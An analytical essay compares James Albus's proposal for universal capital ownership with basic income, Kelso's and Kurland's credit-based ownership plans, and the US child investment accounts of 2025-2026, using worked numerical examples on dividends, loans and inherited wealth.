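A basic income gives people money without giving them an asset. *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (2003) describes a proposal by the writer Marshall Brain to pay every American adult $25,000 a year. At the time this would have cost about $5.4 trillion, nearly half of US output. Brain's plan resembles Albus's earlier one in that it would raise part of the money from a national mutual fund, but the recipients would own no shares, and a later Congress could cut their payments.

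Congress would find it harder to take away people's shares than their basic income, although it could tax the dividends heavily. But a basic income arrives in full even when profits fall. It also fits one of the axioms on Albus's website, that individuals are the best judges of their own betterment. Some people would reasonably prefer cash to a loan that they must invest. Albus could answer that people who spent the loan on groceries would have no investment to repay it from.

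When the state owns the factories, it also decides what happens to their profits. In *The Capitalist Manifesto*, Kelso and Adler (1958) argued that this leaves people economically unfree. Someone who criticizes the government may be criticizing the country's only employer. Albus kept firms privately owned, and under his 2011 plan citizens would own their investments individually. Officials would still have some control over investment through the list of approved funds.

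### Kelso's principles

Albus's idea is much closer to that of Louis Kelso, who wrote the *Manifesto* with the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Kelso treated labor and capital as separate ways of producing wealth. According to the Center for Economic and Social Justice, which Norman Kurland led, Kelso considered access to capital ownership as basic a human right as the right to the fruits of one's labor.

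The *Manifesto* contains three principles of justice, which Kurland called the clearest he had encountered. Everyone has a right to take part in production, through labor or capital. Each person should receive what their labor and capital contributed. Nobody should own so much capital that others cannot earn a living from theirs. Albus agreed with the first principle, but his promise of no ceiling conflicts with the third.

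Many economists reject Kelso's claim that capital produces most output, as a blog by his supporters acknowledges (The Global Justice Movement Website, 2026). Suppose a worker digs 2 cubic meters of earth a day with a shovel and 100 with an excavator. Kelso would credit most of the 100 to the excavator, but it digs nothing without a driver, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

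This objection is weaker against Albus's proposals because his factories would run mostly without workers. He also justified dividends mainly by people's need for an income, regardless of how much of the output their capital had produced.

### Kurland's credit and Albus's compulsory saving

Kurland turned Kelso's principles into a proposal for the Federal Reserve. A local bank would lend a citizen money to buy shares, then sell the loan to the Federal Reserve for newly created money. The shares' dividends would repay the loan, and the new money would then go out of circulation. Kurland called this "pure credit", because it relies on a promise of future profit and needs no earlier savings.

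Albus agreed with Kurland on the central point, that people without savings should be able to buy capital with central bank credit and repay it from profits. Both also left current owners' property alone. They differed on most of the terms:

| | Albus's website and 2011 book | Kurland's 1998 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | $6,000 per person a year, enough to double investment | Investment already under way, about $4,000 per person a year |
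| Cost of credit | About 3% a year, including insurance | 0.5% or less to the Federal Reserve, plus the bank's markup |
| What citizens buy | Approved funds, including established mutual funds | Shares that finance growth, with full voting rights |
| Losses | Insurance against default | Private insurance, perhaps covering 80% to 90% of a loan |
| Restraint on inflation | Compulsory saving from pay | Tighter limits on bank lending, and no new credit at full capacity |

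They disagreed most sharply about saving. Kelso and Adler's second book, which the Kelso Institute (2014) republished online, is subtitled *A Proposal to Free Economic Growth from the Slavery of Savings*. Kurland borrowed from Harold Moulton, a former president of the Brookings Institution, who argued that firms build factories because they expect to sell consumer goods, so forcing people to consume less makes the factories less profitable. Moulton also pointed out that American banks had greatly expanded their lending between 1865 and 1895 while prices fell by about 65%.

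That period is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government had printed money to pay for the Civil War and prices in 1865 were unusually high. Moulton's argument is sound when workers and factories are idle, since new credit can then raise both investment and consumption. Once everyone is working, building a factory takes workers away from making something else. At that point Kurland would stop the credit and leave people's pay alone, while Albus would keep lending and withhold more of their pay.

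Kurland's rule is easier on workers, but it would close the route to ownership whenever the economy was doing well. He also did not entirely avoid the inflation problem, because he expected the new credit to free existing savings for uses such as consumer loans and housing, and people who borrow that money will spend it.

Albus's website referred readers to Kurland, Brohawn and Greaney's *Capital Homesteading for Every Citizen* (2004) for a way to organize the loans. The idea of universal ownership was already in his 1976 book, so this reference doesn't show where he got it. Kelso's version was even older, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Albus took the idea from him.

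### When dividends fail or come too late

Suppose a retired woman has repaid her loans and lives on $21,000 a year from a single investment fund. If the fund fails, she is poor again. Protecting borrowers' personal assets, as Kurland wanted, would let her keep her home but would not replace her lost income. If she had divided her money equally among ten funds, one failure would have cost her only $2,100 a year. Spreading her money would help less in a recession. Companies in the S&P 500 cut their dividends by about a fifth in 2009, and a cut of that size would leave her with $16,800 however many funds she had.

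So an income floor that depends on shares can fall just when people need it. Albus could have added a guaranteed minimum, but the government would need taxes to pay for it, and the guarantee would be a small basic income.

A woman of 30 might become too ill to work in the plan's first year. If she borrows $8,000 a year to invest and her funds return 7%, she will have repaid her first loan after 19 years, and that investment will start to pay her $560 a year. Each later loan adds another $560 a year once it is repaid, so she would be about 76 before her dividends reached $15,000 a year. Larger loans in later years would shorten the wait but not remove it. A child in a poor family has the same problem, because the child needs food long before the dividends would arrive.

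Albus imagined a world in which every disabled or elderly person could afford assisted living, which cost about $39,000 a year in the US in 2011. Equal access to credit does not provide for people whose costs are much higher than average. Capital Homestead, the website of a coalition that promotes Kurland's program, proposes accounts for children, disabled people and the unemployed, along with vouchers for the poor. Albus's plan would need similar support, at least for its first few decades.

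### The heir

The Global Justice Movement Website (2020) explained that capital produces more capital because owners tend to reinvest what they don't spend. Suppose a man inherits $10 million, earns 7% a year, spends 2% of the fortune each year and reinvests the rest. After forty years he has about $70 million, and his yearly income has grown from $700,000 to $4.9 million. A citizen who borrowed $8,000 every year and invested it at the same return would by then be collecting $11,800 a year.

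The heir's share of national income depends on how fast the economy grows. Over the forty years, it more than triples if the economy grows by 2% a year, but falls by about a third if growth is 6%, the low end of Albus's forecast. Faster growth would probably raise his return as well, but great fortunes are much easier to defend in the economy Albus expected than in the one the US has had.

The Capital Homestead program would tax heirs on any part of an inheritance that took their wealth above a limit, for example $1 million, not counting their main home. Albus's website traces economic justice partly to the biblical Jubilee, when every fifty years creditors canceled debts and land went back to its original owners. Albus shared the Jubilee's concern for the poor but would have left existing fortunes in place.

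### Lords and serfs

In 2013 BlueInk Review noted that Albus had admitted the gap between rich and poor might continue to grow. The reviewer objected that this looked like another path to the lord-and-serf system Albus wanted to avoid.

A growing income gap need not leave ordinary people worse off. If one person earns $50,000, another earns $5 million and both incomes double, the gap doubles too, but the ratio between them stays the same. A serf was unfree mainly because he owned no land and could not leave his lord's. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* similarly argues that workers who own no part of the machines become "serfs". Someone with enough dividends to live on can turn down a bad job, however rich the employer is.

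This reply handles work well but politics poorly. Kurland quoted the nineteenth-century senator Daniel Webster, who said that power "naturally and necessarily follows property". If Webster was right, an heir with $70 million can do far more than his neighbors to influence which funds the government approves or how much credit citizens get. Rich buyers can also bid up land prices until a dividend that once covered the rent no longer does. Albus's floor would have to rise with the cost of living near good schools and hospitals, and someone would have to defend it in Congress.

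### Investment accounts in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, called Trump accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028, which costs about $3.6 billion a year. Since July 4, 2026, families and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-fee funds that track US stock indexes, and children generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children, most of them too old for the federal deposit.

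At a 7% return after inflation, $1,000 grows to only about $3,400 in eighteen years if the family adds nothing. A child whose family adds $5,000 every year would have about $173,000, roughly fifty times as much.

They also lack the loans central to Albus's plan. He wanted to lend every adult about $8,000 a year, which would total roughly 500 times what the Treasury spends on the deposits. At a 7% return, a single $8,000 loan would leave the borrower about $7,500 better off after eighteen years. But if the return were only 2%, the borrower would owe about $1,900 more than the investment was worth, while the child with the $1,000 gift would have about $1,400. A gift is safer than a loan, but a government can afford to give much less than it can lend.

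In May 2026 Fortune reported that Senator Ted Cruz had described Trump accounts as Social Security personal accounts. They are far too small for that purpose. If nobody touched the $1,000 until the child was 65, it would grow to about $81,000 and earn $5,700 a year. The average retired worker receives nearly $25,000 a year from Social Security.

Connecticut puts more money into fewer accounts. The state invests $3,200 for every baby whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. It expects each account to be worth $11,000 to $24,000, depending on when the owner claims it between the ages of 18 and 30. The owner can use the money for education, a home, a business or retirement. Unlike Albus's equal loans, the program favors children from low-income families, but an owner who spends the money on college tuition no longer has a share in any machines.

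Some current proposals for universal accounts are closer to Albus's. In *Affordability Crisis and AI*, Hill revives Kelso's idea of a general stock ownership plan, a large portfolio that would pay millions of people a second income. Hill's proposal resembles the National Mutual Fund more than the 2011 plan because people would share one portfolio.

Kurland's program also survives, now called the Economic Democracy Act. The Center for Economic and Social Justice's *Overcoming the Collateral Barrier to Capital Ownership for Every Citizen* describes interest-free, insured credit for buying newly issued shares, without taking any of workers' own money. The proposal therefore includes borrowing, which Trump accounts lack, but not Albus's compulsory saving.

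Its supporters also promise large gains. Under the Capital Homestead projection, a child could accumulate nearly $500,000 by age 65 and collect $1.6 million in after-tax dividends along the way. If the holding grew steadily from zero, it would average about $250,000, so dividends would have to average about 10% of that a year. The website describes this projection as conservative, but 10% is well above the long-run return on US shares after inflation, even with price gains included.
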